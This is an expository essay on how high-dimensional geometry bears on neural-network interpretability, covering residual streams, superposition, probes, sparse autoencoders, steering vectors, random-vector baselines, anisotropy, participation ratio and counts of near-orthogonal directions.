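# High-dimensional geometry and the interpretability of neural networks: what it misleads about and what it explains

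## Activations, directions and the claims built on them

Interpretability research examines the inside of a trained neural network to find out how it arrives at its outputs. Much of its evidence is geometric. Researchers record the numbers a network computes on the way to an answer and treat each list as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. They then report that two concepts lie at right angles, that true and false statements form separate clusters, or that moving a point in one direction makes a chatbot refuse a request. How strong this evidence is depends on how spaces with so many dimensions behave, and intuitions from two or three dimensions are a poor guide.

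### Activations and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a probability for each token that might come next. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of d numbers for every token in the text. This list is the activation, and d is the width of the model, typically from several hundred to over ten thousand.

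The models behind today's AI assistants are mostly transformers, and a transformer layer does not overwrite the activation it receives. It adds to it. An attention module gathers information from other tokens in the text and adds a vector of d numbers; a second module, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on one token at a time and adds another. With h for the activation:

h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

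After twenty layers, the activation is therefore the token's starting vector plus forty additions. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. They picture it as a shared channel that every component adds to and every later component takes its input from. This picture goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still uses it. The survey's version of the formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that it treats as a reweighting of the terms.

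Because the network works by addition, it helps to think of an activation as a point when asking which other activations lie near it, and as an arrow from the origin when asking which vectors add up to it.

Individual coordinates often carry little meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one can multiply every word vector in a model by an invertible matrix, multiply the weights that follow by the inverse, and get identical outputs from different coordinates. It describes the residual stream's coordinates as arbitrary in the same way. Inside an MLP, however, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately and so singles out the axes, which researchers call neurons. Even there, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have therefore shifted their search from single coordinates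 to directions.

### Dot products, angles and projections

Claims about activations and directions rely mostly on four quantities. The vectors x = (3, 4) and b = (2, 0) are enough to illustrate them.

The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, so x·b = 3×2 + 4×0 = 6. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, so x has length √(9 + 16) = 5 and b has length 2. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths, here 6/(5×2) = 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. The projection of x onto b is the part of x that lies along the line through b. Its length is the dot product divided by the length of b, 6/2 = 3, and the projection is the vector (3, 0).

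Doubling b doubles the dot product to 12 but leaves the cosine at 0.6 and the projection at 3. The same formulas work for d coordinates, with d terms in each sum. Two vectors are orthogonal if their cosine is exactly 0, and near-orthogonal if it is within a stated tolerance of 0.

The angle between two activations also depends partly on the coordinates used to measure it. Shrinking the second axis to a quarter of its size changes x to (3, 1) and leaves b unchanged, which raises their cosine from 0.6 to 0.95. By Elhage and colleagues' argument, a network whose next weights undo the shrinking would compute the same outputs as before.

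### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input whose value the network represents, such as whether the text is about tennis or whether it is a question. Researchers have not settled on a definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three without committing to any, while Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature changes what the model does.

Most of the geometric claims start from the idea that features are directions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, illustrate it with the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". A good representation of that headline should hold several facts at once: that it concerns tennis, that it mentions each of the two players, that the event took place in England, that the win was decisive. Under linear representation, the activation x is a sum with one term per feature:

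x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here m is the number of features, zᵢ is the value of feature i for this input, and aᵢ is a vector of d numbers that is the same for every input. For the headline, nearly all the z's are zero, and k is the number that are not. The activation has to be a linear function of the feature values, but the feature values can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the text.

The idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions is older than today's language models. In 2013 *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* described a surprising result about word vectors, the lists of numbers that a small network learns for each word. Subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding the vector for "Woman" gives a vector closest to the one for "Queen". This suggested that gender was a direction that could be added or subtracted.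 Much evidence for linear representation has accumulated since, but so have counterexamples in which a concept occupies a curved surface or several interacting subspaces. Barez and colleagues conclude that linear representation is a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems right.

### Superposition

If all features had directions at right angles to each other, a network of width d could hold at most d features, and language appears to need many more. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the feature vectors cannot all be orthogonal. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this regime with three inequalities: there are far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than patterns of active features.

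Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives an example with five feature vectors of length 1 in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart. If features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, projecting the activation onto the first vector gives 1 + cos 72° = 1.31 instead of 1. The extra 0.31 is interference, the error in reading one feature that comes from other active features. The error is larger for vectors 144 degrees apart, such as those for features 1 and 3. When only feature 1 is active, the reading for feature 3 is −0.81 instead of 0. A network can remove negative readings with ReLU, a common nonlinearity that sets negative numbers to zero.

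The pentagon comes from a 2022 experiment in which Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to pass five features through two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network represented four of them, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 per cent it represented all five, as a pentagon. The result made superposition a working assumption for much of the field, though the experimenters wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because other researchers have shown that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

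### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors

Researchers cannot see the aᵢ and zᵢ directly. They have activations, and three common tools for getting from activations to claims about features.

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict a property of the input from the activation. Its output is a single dot product, b·x, usually compared with a threshold. Levine's example is the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table". A probe for grammatical number takes the activation at the last token and predicts that the subject is plural whenever b·x exceeds some number c. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write out what such a probe measures if the activation really is a sum of feature vectors:

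bᵢ·x = z₁(bᵢ·a₁) + z₂(bᵢ·a₂) + … + zₘ(bᵢ·aₘ)

The result is accurate when bᵢ·aᵢ is 1 and the products with the other active features are small or cancel. Linear accessibility is the stronger claim that this works for every feature, and it does not follow from linear representation. The probe vector bᵢ can point in a different direction from the feature vector aᵢ.

Probes need labelled examples, so they find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of vectors and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

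x̂ = c + f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + … + f_F(x)w_F

The rebuilt activation is x̂, the w's are the F dictionary vectors, and c is a constant vector. Each coefficient fᵢ(x) is a dot product of x with a learned vector, plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, and the penalty pushes most of them to zero. People are tempted to read the w's as the network's own feature vectors because the formula has the same form as the sum of features above.

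Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model. Their dictionaries held roughly 1, 4 and 34 million vectors. On average, fewer than 300 vectors were active on a given token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. One vector in the largest dictionary was active on text mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge and on images of it. About 65 per cent of the vectors in that dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

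A steering vector is for changing behaviour. While the model runs, one replaces the activation h with

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α sets how strong the push is. In Levine's sentence, v steers towards the plural if adding it makes "are" more probable relative to "is". The usual recipe for v is a difference between two averages: the mean activation over texts that show the behaviour, minus the mean over texts that do not. An early version, Activation Addition, subtracted the activations of just one pair of prompts. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes how its successor, Contrastive Activation Addition, averages over many pairs, and adopts that construction as the simpler and better-supported choice. Averaging does not remove every unwanted difference, however. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the two sets of texts often differ in length, syntax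 or answer format as well as in the intended concept. If the positive examples are all longer, the difference of means will contain an arrow for length, however many pairs go into it.

### What unstructured data would show

If a friend with a cold drinks ginger tea and recovers in ten days, that is little evidence that the tea helped, since most colds clear up in about that time anyway. To judge the tea, we need to know how long colds last without it. That duration is a null baseline, the result we would expect to measure if the claimed effect were absent.

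Any geometric finding about activations needs to be compared with a control, which can be random vectors, shuffled labels or a network with random weights. A measured angle, cluster or separation is evidence of structure only if it differs from what unstructured data in the same space would show.

The "King" and "Queen" arithmetic is an early example of a claim that lacked a baseline. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, pointed out that most studies excluded the three input words from the possible answers. When Linzen let them back in, the word nearest to the computed point was the starting word ("King", in the famous example) 93 per cent of the time. Linzen then tried a baseline that skips the arithmetic and returns the starting word's nearest neighbour. It was right 70 per cent of the time for singular and plural pairs such as "banana" and "bananas",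 because plurals lie so close to their singulars that almost any small step will reach them.

The arithmetic still beat the baselines in every category Linzen tested. In one set of word vectors, its overall accuracy was 0.60, compared with 0.24 for the baseline without the arrow. In another set, the figures were 0.53 and 0.11. The second set is better evidence for consistent arrows, despite the lower overall accuracy, because the improvement over the baseline was larger. However, *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) later found that the arrows for different word pairs were too dissimilar to support a literal reading of the arithmetic.

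In 2009, neuroscientists ran this kind of check on a dead salmon. They put it in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" regions using a standard analysis that did not correct for the number of places it tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, an older transformer language model, with random weights and no training, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Several directions in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment with better than trivial accuracy. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, but a random network still gives different words different vectors, and the words in a review often indicate whether the reviewer liked the film.

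A correction for multiple tests removes the stray correlations. Results that look large compared with chance but ordinary compared with a randomised network are harder to judge, because the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. A finding can pass one baseline test and fail another, since shuffled labels test whether a probe is flexible enough to fit anything, while random weights test whether training contributed to the result.

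Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five different collections of text and found that any two of the SAEs shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, usually produced no overlap, and never more than 15 per cent. This is good evidence that not every method of breaking activations into directions produces as much overlap as SAEs do. It is weaker evidence about the network, because both methods were applied to the same structured data, and SAEs trained on unstructured activations might overlap by a different amount.

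## How long random vectors are and what angles they make

Gaussian vectors are the simplest unstructured data to compare activations with. Each is a list of d independent numbers drawn from the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and is equally likely to point in any direction. A few lines of algebra give its typical length and its typical angle with another vector.

### Length and distance

The squared length of a random vector g is g₁² + g₂² + … + g_d². Each term has mean 1, because the entries of g have mean 0 and variance 1. Each term has variance 2, because the fourth power of an entry averages 3, and 3 − 1² = 2. Means add, and so do variances when the terms are independent, so the squared length has mean d and variance 2d. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) uses both values in its proofs.

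To get from the squared length to the length, write the squared length as d + e, where e is small compared with d. Then

√(d + e) ≈ √d + e/(2√d)

The squared length typically differs from d by √(2d), so the length typically differs from √d by √(2d)/(2√d) = 1/√2, or about 0.71, regardless of d. At d = 4,096 the length is 64 give or take 0.71, a spread of about 1 per cent. In three dimensions the spread is nearly the same, 0.67, but the average length is only 1.6, so the spread is 42 per cent of the average.

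In high dimensions, random vectors rarely fall near the origin, even though the bell curve makes it the most likely single point, because there is very little volume there. Shrinking the radius of a ball by a factor of 1 − ε multiplies its volume by (1 − ε)^d. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, compare this to peeling an orange and finding almost nothing left. A peel with a thickness of 0.1 per cent of the radius holds 0.3 per cent of the volume in three dimensions and 98 per cent in 4,096.

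Activations can also lie in a thin shell. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, confirmed this for eighteen language models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. This is only weak evidence that activations resemble Gaussian vectors, because the rescaling steps in every layer also constrain their lengths.

Distances behave the same way. The difference between two independent Gaussian vectors is also a list of independent bell-curve numbers, each with variance 2. Its length is √2 times that of a single vector, with √2 times the spread, so the distance is about √(2d), give or take 1. At d = 4,096 that is 90.5 ± 1. Among 1,000 such points there are 499,500 pairs, and all but a handful of the distances would fall between 86 and 95, so a point's nearest neighbour is almost as far away as its farthest.

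Two Gaussian vectors and the line between their tips form a triangle with sides of about √d, √d and √(2d), so by Pythagoras the angle between the vectors is close to a right angle.

### Angles

The cosine of the angle between two random vectors does not depend on their lengths, so we can use two random unit vectors, u and v. Rotating both together leaves the angle unchanged, so we can turn the space until v lies along the first axis. The cosine is then u₁, the first coordinate of u. It is as likely to be positive as negative, so its mean is 0. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has variance 1/d and standard deviation 1/√d. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) reach the same result in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* by expanding the dot product coordinate by coordinate.

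The exact probability density of the cosine z between two random directions in d dimensions is proportional to (1 − z²)^((d−3)/2). *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses this distribution as a significance baseline. In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so every cosine from −1 to 1 is equally likely. When d is large, the distribution is very close to a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√d, so most cosines are near zero. We wouldn't expect this from everyday experience in three dimensions.

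| Width d | Typical length of a Gaussian vector | Standard deviation of the cosine | Range of 99.7% of angles | A cosine of 0.1, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 27.7 | 0.036 | 90° ± 6.2° | 2.8 |
| 4,096 | 64.0 | 0.016 | 90° ± 2.7° | 6.4 |
| 8,192 | 90.5 | 0.011 | 90° ± 1.9° | 9.1 |

### Concentration of measure

Lengths, distances and cosines are all examples of concentration of measure, the tendency of smooth functions of many independent variables to stay close to one value. The French mathematician Paul Lévy found the version for the sphere, and Vitali Milman developed it into a general principle in the early 1970s. Take any function f that assigns a number to each point of the unit sphere and changes by no more than the distance the point moves. Lévy's result is that f has nearly the same value almost everywhere. If M is its median and u is a random point on the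 sphere, then

P(|f(u) − M| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(d − 2)t²/2)

The dot product with a fixed unit vector is such a function, and its median is 0. With d = 4,096 and t = 0.1, the inequality puts the chance of a cosine beyond ±0.1 below three in a billion. Bandeira and colleagues describe the same fact in terms of volume. If one direction is called north, nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies in a thin slab around the equator. Any direction could have been chosen as north, so this is true of every equator.

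The inequality covers many functions besides the cosine with one fixed vector, including the largest cosine between u and any of a thousand fixed vectors, and the distance from u to the nearest of a thousand fixed points. Concentration makes these quantities predictable but not necessarily small. For example, the median of the largest of a thousand cosines is well above zero. The function f also has to be fixed before the random point is drawn. If a researcher searches the data for the direction with the best separation, f depends on the points and the inequality no longer applies.

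### Two opposite lessons

Two random vectors with 4,096 dimensions have a cosine within 0.03 of zero 95 per cent of the time. Suppose a researcher extracts one vector for honesty and one for politeness from a model of width 4,096 and measures a cosine of 0.01. That near-orthogonality would not be a surprising finding, because we should expect it if the two vectors have nothing to do with each other, or if the extraction failed and both are noise.

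In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) warns that it is easy to read too much into angles near 90° in high dimensions. Oskin's example comes from small language models trained from different random seeds and aligned by the directions they use to predict tokens. In two of these models, the sets of directions representing concepts were about 90° apart. Oskin correctly describes these sets as indistinguishable from unrelated ones, and does not suggest that the second model's concepts were arranged to avoid the first's.

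Conversely, a cosine that looks negligible can be very large compared with chance. At d = 4,096, a cosine of 0.1 is an angle of 84 degrees, which most people would call a right angle on a diagram. But that cosine is 6.4 standard deviations from zero, and two random vectors would have a cosine at least that far from zero only about once in seven billion tries.

Patrawala and colleagues relied on this lesson to test the common picture that each layer builds on the output of earlier ones. They compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the vectors from adjacent layers partly opposed each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The angle is only 102 degrees, but in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a width of 4,096, a cosine of −0.2 is almost thirteen standard deviations below zero, the mean for random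 vectors. The researchers counted any cosine of −0.1 or below as one layer correcting the one before it.

This count of standard deviations assumes that all 4,096 directions are equally likely, which is usually false for activations.

### Activations do not point in all directions equally

Activations usually have a mean far from zero. Each activation is μ + r, where μ is the mean over many texts and r is the part that varies. In the dot product of two unrelated activations, the terms containing r average to zero, leaving |μ|². The average cosine is therefore about |μ|² divided by the average squared length of an activation, instead of 0.

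*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) made this problem widely known. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the average cosine between random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh described the activations as anisotropic, meaning that they point in some directions more than others, and pictured them as a narrow cone. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, a word whose uses in different sentences average 0.95 is less similar to itself than to a random word, even though 0.95 alone would suggest that its representation hardly depends on context. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's random-pair average from the similarities measured in that layer.

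Activations in newer models still have a large mean. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, found that the mean's length was 33 to 44 per cent of the average activation length throughout most of Phi-2, a Microsoft model of width 2,560. Squaring those shares gives an average cosine of roughly 0.11 to 0.19 for unrelated tokens, which is five to ten standard deviations above zero by the 1/√d rule. In a copy of the network with random weights, the share was 54 to 78 per cent, so a large mean does not by itself show that the network has learned anything.

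We should subtract the mean before comparing angles, but that doesn't imply the trained network can do without it. When Tuomi removed the activations' component along the mean at layer 10, about nine times as many MLP neurons fired strongly, while removing the same amount along a random direction had little effect.

A few coordinates can also be much larger than the rest. If each vector has 4,095 ordinary coordinates of variance 1 and one coordinate that is always 64, that one coordinate adds 4,096 to every dot product, and each vector's squared length is about 8,191. Any two such vectors therefore have a cosine of about 0.5, even though their other 4,095 coordinates are unrelated.

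Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that something like this caused much of the narrow cone. They split the average cosine into each coordinate's contribution. In two layers of XLNet, another early transformer, one coordinate out of 768 contributed more than 99 per cent of the average cosine. In the last layer, the top coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others had a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.77.

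A large coordinate that never changes raises every cosine by a similar amount and leaves their ranking mostly intact. A coordinate with a large variance changes the ranking more, because it determines which pairs look similar. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for this by deleting the dominant coordinate and correlating the old cosines with the new ones. The new cosines explained only 3 per cent of the variance in the old ones in the last layer of XLNet, and 5 per cent in the second-to-last layer of BERT. For Word2vec, whose word vectors do not depend on context, the figure was 99.8 per cent. The dominant coordinates did not influence the models' predictions to the same degree. Standardising each coordinate, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, made the cosines agree better with human judgements of word similarity.

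Researchers now call the extreme cases massive activations. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), a handful of coordinates at a single token position reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), which draws mainly on Llama and Qwen models, describes them as a feature of intermediate layers only. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found large differences between models, with values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Scale does not make massive activations inevitable. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that avoided the usual outliers because its developers chose a different optimizer.

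### The participation ratio

Subtracting the mean leaves the problem of unequal variances. Suppose the activations are centred, and use their principal axes as coordinates. These are the directions from principal component analysis, along which the data are uncorrelated. Let λ₁, λ₂, …, λ_d be the variances along them. For two independent activations x and y,

x·y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_d y_d

Each term has mean 0. The variance of the first is λ₁ × λ₁ = λ₁², and likewise for the rest. The terms are uncorrelated, so the dot product has variance λ₁² + … + λ_d². The squared length of an activation averages λ₁ + … + λ_d. If the lengths do not vary much, we can divide by this average to get the cosine:

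standard deviation of the cosine ≈ √(λ₁² + … + λ_d²) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d) = 1/√PR

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

PR is the participation ratio, a standard measure of effective dimension. It equals d when all the variances are equal, and 1 when all the variance lies along one line. If 50 directions share the variance equally and the rest have none, PR is 50 and the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√50 ≈ 0.14, whether the width is 768 or 8,192. A cosine of 0.1, which is remarkable in the table above, is within one standard deviation here.

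The average cosine between random pairs cannot replace this ratio. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) explains that researchers often use the average cosine to measure isotropy, but that it does not capture how evenly the variance is spread. Centring the data can bring the average cosine to zero without changing PR.

Several recent measurements of PR are far below the width of the model. Guda used prompts that call for a one-word answer and measured PR after removing only the direction of the predicted token. When Guda also removed the directions of highest variance, the remainder still varied over relatively few directions. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measured small models, using one vector per vocabulary token at each layer.

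| What was measured | Width | Participation ratio | Implied standard deviation of the cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin, middle layers | 768 | about 10 | 0.32 |
| Oskin, last layer | 768 | 70 or more | 0.12 or less |
| *Through the Looking Glass*, first five layers | 768 | 98–107 | 0.10 |
| Guda, one-word-answer prompts | thousands | below 10 | above 0.32 |
| Guda, after removing high-variance directions | thousands | 28–64 | 0.13–0.19 |

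Equal variance is hard to get even when models are trained for it. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* examined image models whose training pushes their outputs towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in all directions. The participation ratio stayed low throughout training.

Other measures give very different results. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million activations of each type they studied in Llama 3.1 8B and reported that the residual stream's effective dimension was around 90 per cent of its width. They excluded activations of extreme length and used effective rank, which is based on entropy and standard deviations, whereas the participation ratio uses variances.

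Both kinds of result can be true of the same data. Suppose 4,095 directions have variance 1 and one has variance 4,095. The participation ratio is 4, because half the variance lies along one line. The effective rank is about 3,900, because nearly every direction has some variance. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that the two measures can disagree when many small variances add up, because effective rank is more sensitive to them. Effective rank better indicates how many directions a network uses at all. We need the participation ratio for the spread of cosines, because a cosine weights directions by their variance.

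The formula is rough in this example. It gives a standard deviation of 0.5, but the true value for Gaussian data is 0.34, because the pairs with the largest dot products also tend to contain the longest vectors. Scaling each centred activation to length 1 before computing the participation ratio makes the formula exact, provided the scaled vectors still have mean zero.

The number of samples also limits the participation ratio, which cannot exceed n − 1 for n activations. Noise spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions would give only about 190 if we measured it on 200 samples. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) counts the singular values above a threshold and reports an effective rank of 59 out of 4,096 for a middle layer of a Llama model. But it used only 200 prompts, so the effective rank could not have exceeded 200 for any model.

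### A covariance-matched baseline for a cosine

Patrawala and colleagues checked their result against a more realistic baseline by comparing what one layer added at one token with what the next layer added at a different token. This keeps each layer's mean, unequal variances and outliers, and removes only the link between the two layers at the same token. The cosines had a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, as if the vectors were random in about 940 dimensions instead of 4,096. This put their threshold of −0.1 three standard deviations from the mean instead of six.

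The finding still holds, because the typical correction of −0.2 is about six standard deviations from the mean. Training provides independent evidence, since adjacent layers of OLMo 7B showed no consistent opposition 5 per cent of the way through training but did later. However, a single cosine of −0.1 is much weaker evidence than the first calculation suggested.

When there are plenty of real activations, re-pairing them is the easiest baseline. The alternative is to simulate vectors that have the same mean and covariance as the activations but no other structure. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (Quigley, 2026) describes this method for several geometric statistics. The steps for a cosine are as follows.

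1. Collect activations from the layer and the kind of text that the claim is about, ideally many times more than d of them. Decide beforehand whether to leave out the first few tokens, where massive activations tend to occur. Compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ.
2. Find a matrix L with LLᵀ = Σ, and draw vectors μ + Lg, where g is a Gaussian vector of the kind this section began with.
3. Do to these vectors whatever the analysis did to the real ones, such as centring, averaging or subtracting.
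4. Compute the cosine, and repeat the whole procedure several thousand times.
5. Report how many standard deviations the observed cosine lies from the simulated mean, and what share of the simulated cosines are at least as extreme.

The third step is easy to get wrong. Many concept vectors are differences between two averages. Averaging over more texts shrinks the noise in such a vector but does not change how that noise is spread across directions. If the labels are meaningless, the cosine between two of these vectors therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√PR, however many texts go into them. If both vectors subtract the same set of neutral texts, C, they also share the noise in C. With three groups of equal size and no real difference between them, A − C and B − C then have an expected cosine of 0.5. A simulation that draws two separate vectors would miss this, and the shared noise would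 look like a relation between concepts. For probe vectors, the natural baseline is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels, because a probe's weights are not a sample of activations or an average of them.

Quigley checks the simulation by comparing its participation ratio with that of the data. After scaling to unit length, the simulated vectors for Word2Vec missed the data's ratio by 13 standard deviations, so a simulation can fail this check even when it is fitted carefully. When there are fewer than about 2d samples, Quigley blends the covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix, which is called Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. Shrinkage spreads the variance more evenly than in the real data, which makes the simulated cosines too small and the observed cosine look too significant.

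Another option is to whiten the activations, rescaling them so that every direction has equal variance, and go back to the 1/√d rule. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) recommends this for tests of bias in word embeddings because high-variance directions otherwise dominate the cosine. But whitening changes the angle being tested, whereas the matched baseline changes only what we compare the angle with.

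A cosine within the matched baseline may still reflect something the network learned, because training partly shapes the covariance. Falling within the baseline means only that the mean and covariance are enough to account for the cosine. Quigley's measurements of dimension show how much the comparison can matter. A standard estimator of local dimension gave 26 to 27 for two sets of 300-dimensional word embeddings and 61 to 71 for the matched Gaussian data, so most of the reduction from 300 also appears in the baseline. To find out whether the remaining gap between the embeddings and the baseline came from the training text, Quigley trained further embeddings on intact text and on the same text with its words shuffled. The shuffled versions kept at most 13 per cent of the gap.

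## How many near-orthogonal directions fit in a space

In d dimensions, at most d vectors can all be at right angles to each other. Superposition therefore depends on how many vectors fit when the angles only have to be close to 90 degrees. The popular answer is that this number grows exponentially with d. Simon Says' blog post *Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (2025) traces one version of this claim to *Toy Models of Superposition*, which gives the number as exp(n) for n dimensions and refers to the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. Sanderson and Sun cite the same lemma in *How might LLMs store facts* (2024), an explanation for a general audience. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) includes the claim as background.

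The claim is correct about growth as the dimension becomes large. For a model of a given width, though, the number of directions guaranteed to fit can be just two, or it can be many trillions, depending on how close to 90 degrees the angles must be.

### Choosing vectors at random

Suppose we draw N unit vectors at random in d dimensions and want every cosine to lie between −ε and ε. For the cosine of a single pair, a slightly sharper version of Lévy's inequality gives

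P(|cosine| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/2)

There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is less than N²/2. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, a rule that mathematicians call the union bound. Therefore

P(some pair fails) < (N²/2) × 2 exp(−dε²/2) = N² exp(−dε²/2)

If N is at most exp(dε²/4), the right-hand side is at most 1, so the chance of failure is below 1. Some draws must then succeed, so a set of about exp(dε²/4) such vectors exists.

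The exponent contains ε² as well as d, and for real models ε² matters at least as much. Multiplying the guaranteed number of directions by ten takes about 305 extra dimensions if the angles between them may be as small as 80 degrees (ε = 0.174). It takes about 1,200 at 85 degrees (ε = 0.087) and about 30,000 at 89 degrees (ε = 0.017).

If we draw all the vectors at once, one bad pair rules out the whole set. We can guarantee a larger set by adding vectors one at a time and skipping any candidate that is too far from orthogonal to an existing member. Each member rules out at most a fraction 2 exp(−dε²/2) of all directions, so we can keep adding vectors until the set has at least ½ exp(dε²/2) members, which is half the square of the first guarantee.

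| Width d | Smallest angle | Guaranteed, all at once | Guaranteed, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 85° | 4 | 9 |
| 768 | 80° | 330 | 53,000 |
| 4,096 | 85° | 2,400 | 2.9 million |
| 4,096 | 80° | 26 trillion | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 12,288 | 89° | 2 | 3 |
| 12,288 | 85° | 14 billion | 9 × 10¹⁹ |

At 85 degrees and width 4,096, the first argument guarantees fewer vectors than the 4,096 in an orthogonal basis. The second argument shows that almost 3 million fit, so the shortfall comes from the first argument's method. At 89 degrees, neither argument gives a useful number, even for GPT-3's width of 12,288.

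Sanderson and Sun report similar estimates from a viewer, Nick Yoder. Yoder estimated that the number of directions at 85 degrees in 12,288 dimensions is well over 40 billion and probably above 10¹⁷, which the last row of the table confirms. At 89 degrees, Yoder estimated that the number is unremarkable below 250,000 dimensions, about twenty times the width of GPT-3.

A deliberate construction can produce more near-orthogonal vectors than random choice guarantees. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, gives a small example in 768 dimensions. A vector of 768 ones has a cosine of only 0.036 with every coordinate axis, as does a vector that alternates between 1 and −1, and the two are orthogonal to each other. A Hadamard matrix, a square table of 1s and −1s whose rows are all orthogonal to each other, extends this to a full set. Alon (2009), in *Perturbed Identity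 Matrices Have High Rank*, notes that one exists for every power of 2. When d = 4,096, each row makes an angle of 89.1 degrees with each axis. The rows and axes together make 8,192 vectors, whereas random choice guarantees only one at the same tolerance.

The popular claim therefore holds for a network of width 4,096 if cosines of 0.1 are harmless, because hundreds of millions of vectors fit. If the cosines have to stay below 0.02, random placement does not support the claim at that width.

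### The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma

The lemma that people cite for all this is about distances. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published it in 1984. Take any n points in a space of any dimension D, and any ε between 0 and 1. If

d ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

then there is a linear map L into d dimensions such that, for every pair of points x and y on the list,

(1 − ε)|x − y|² ≤ |Lx − Ly|² ≤ (1 + ε)|x − y|²

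Luisto collects several versions in which the constant in front of ln n/ε² ranges from 8 to 200. For small ε, the bound above is close to 8 ln n/ε².

The proof uses a random projection, which multiplies each point by a d × D matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers and divides the result by √d. Take two points x and y, and let v = x − y. Each coordinate of the matrix times v is Gaussian with variance |v|², so the squared length of the projected v is |v|² times the average of d squared standard Gaussian numbers. This average is close to 1, for the same reason that Gaussian vectors all have nearly the same length. It is off by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−d(ε²/4 − ε³/6)). There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so by the union bound, the probability that any pair fails is below 1 once d is as large as the lemma requires. At least one matrix must therefore work for every pair.

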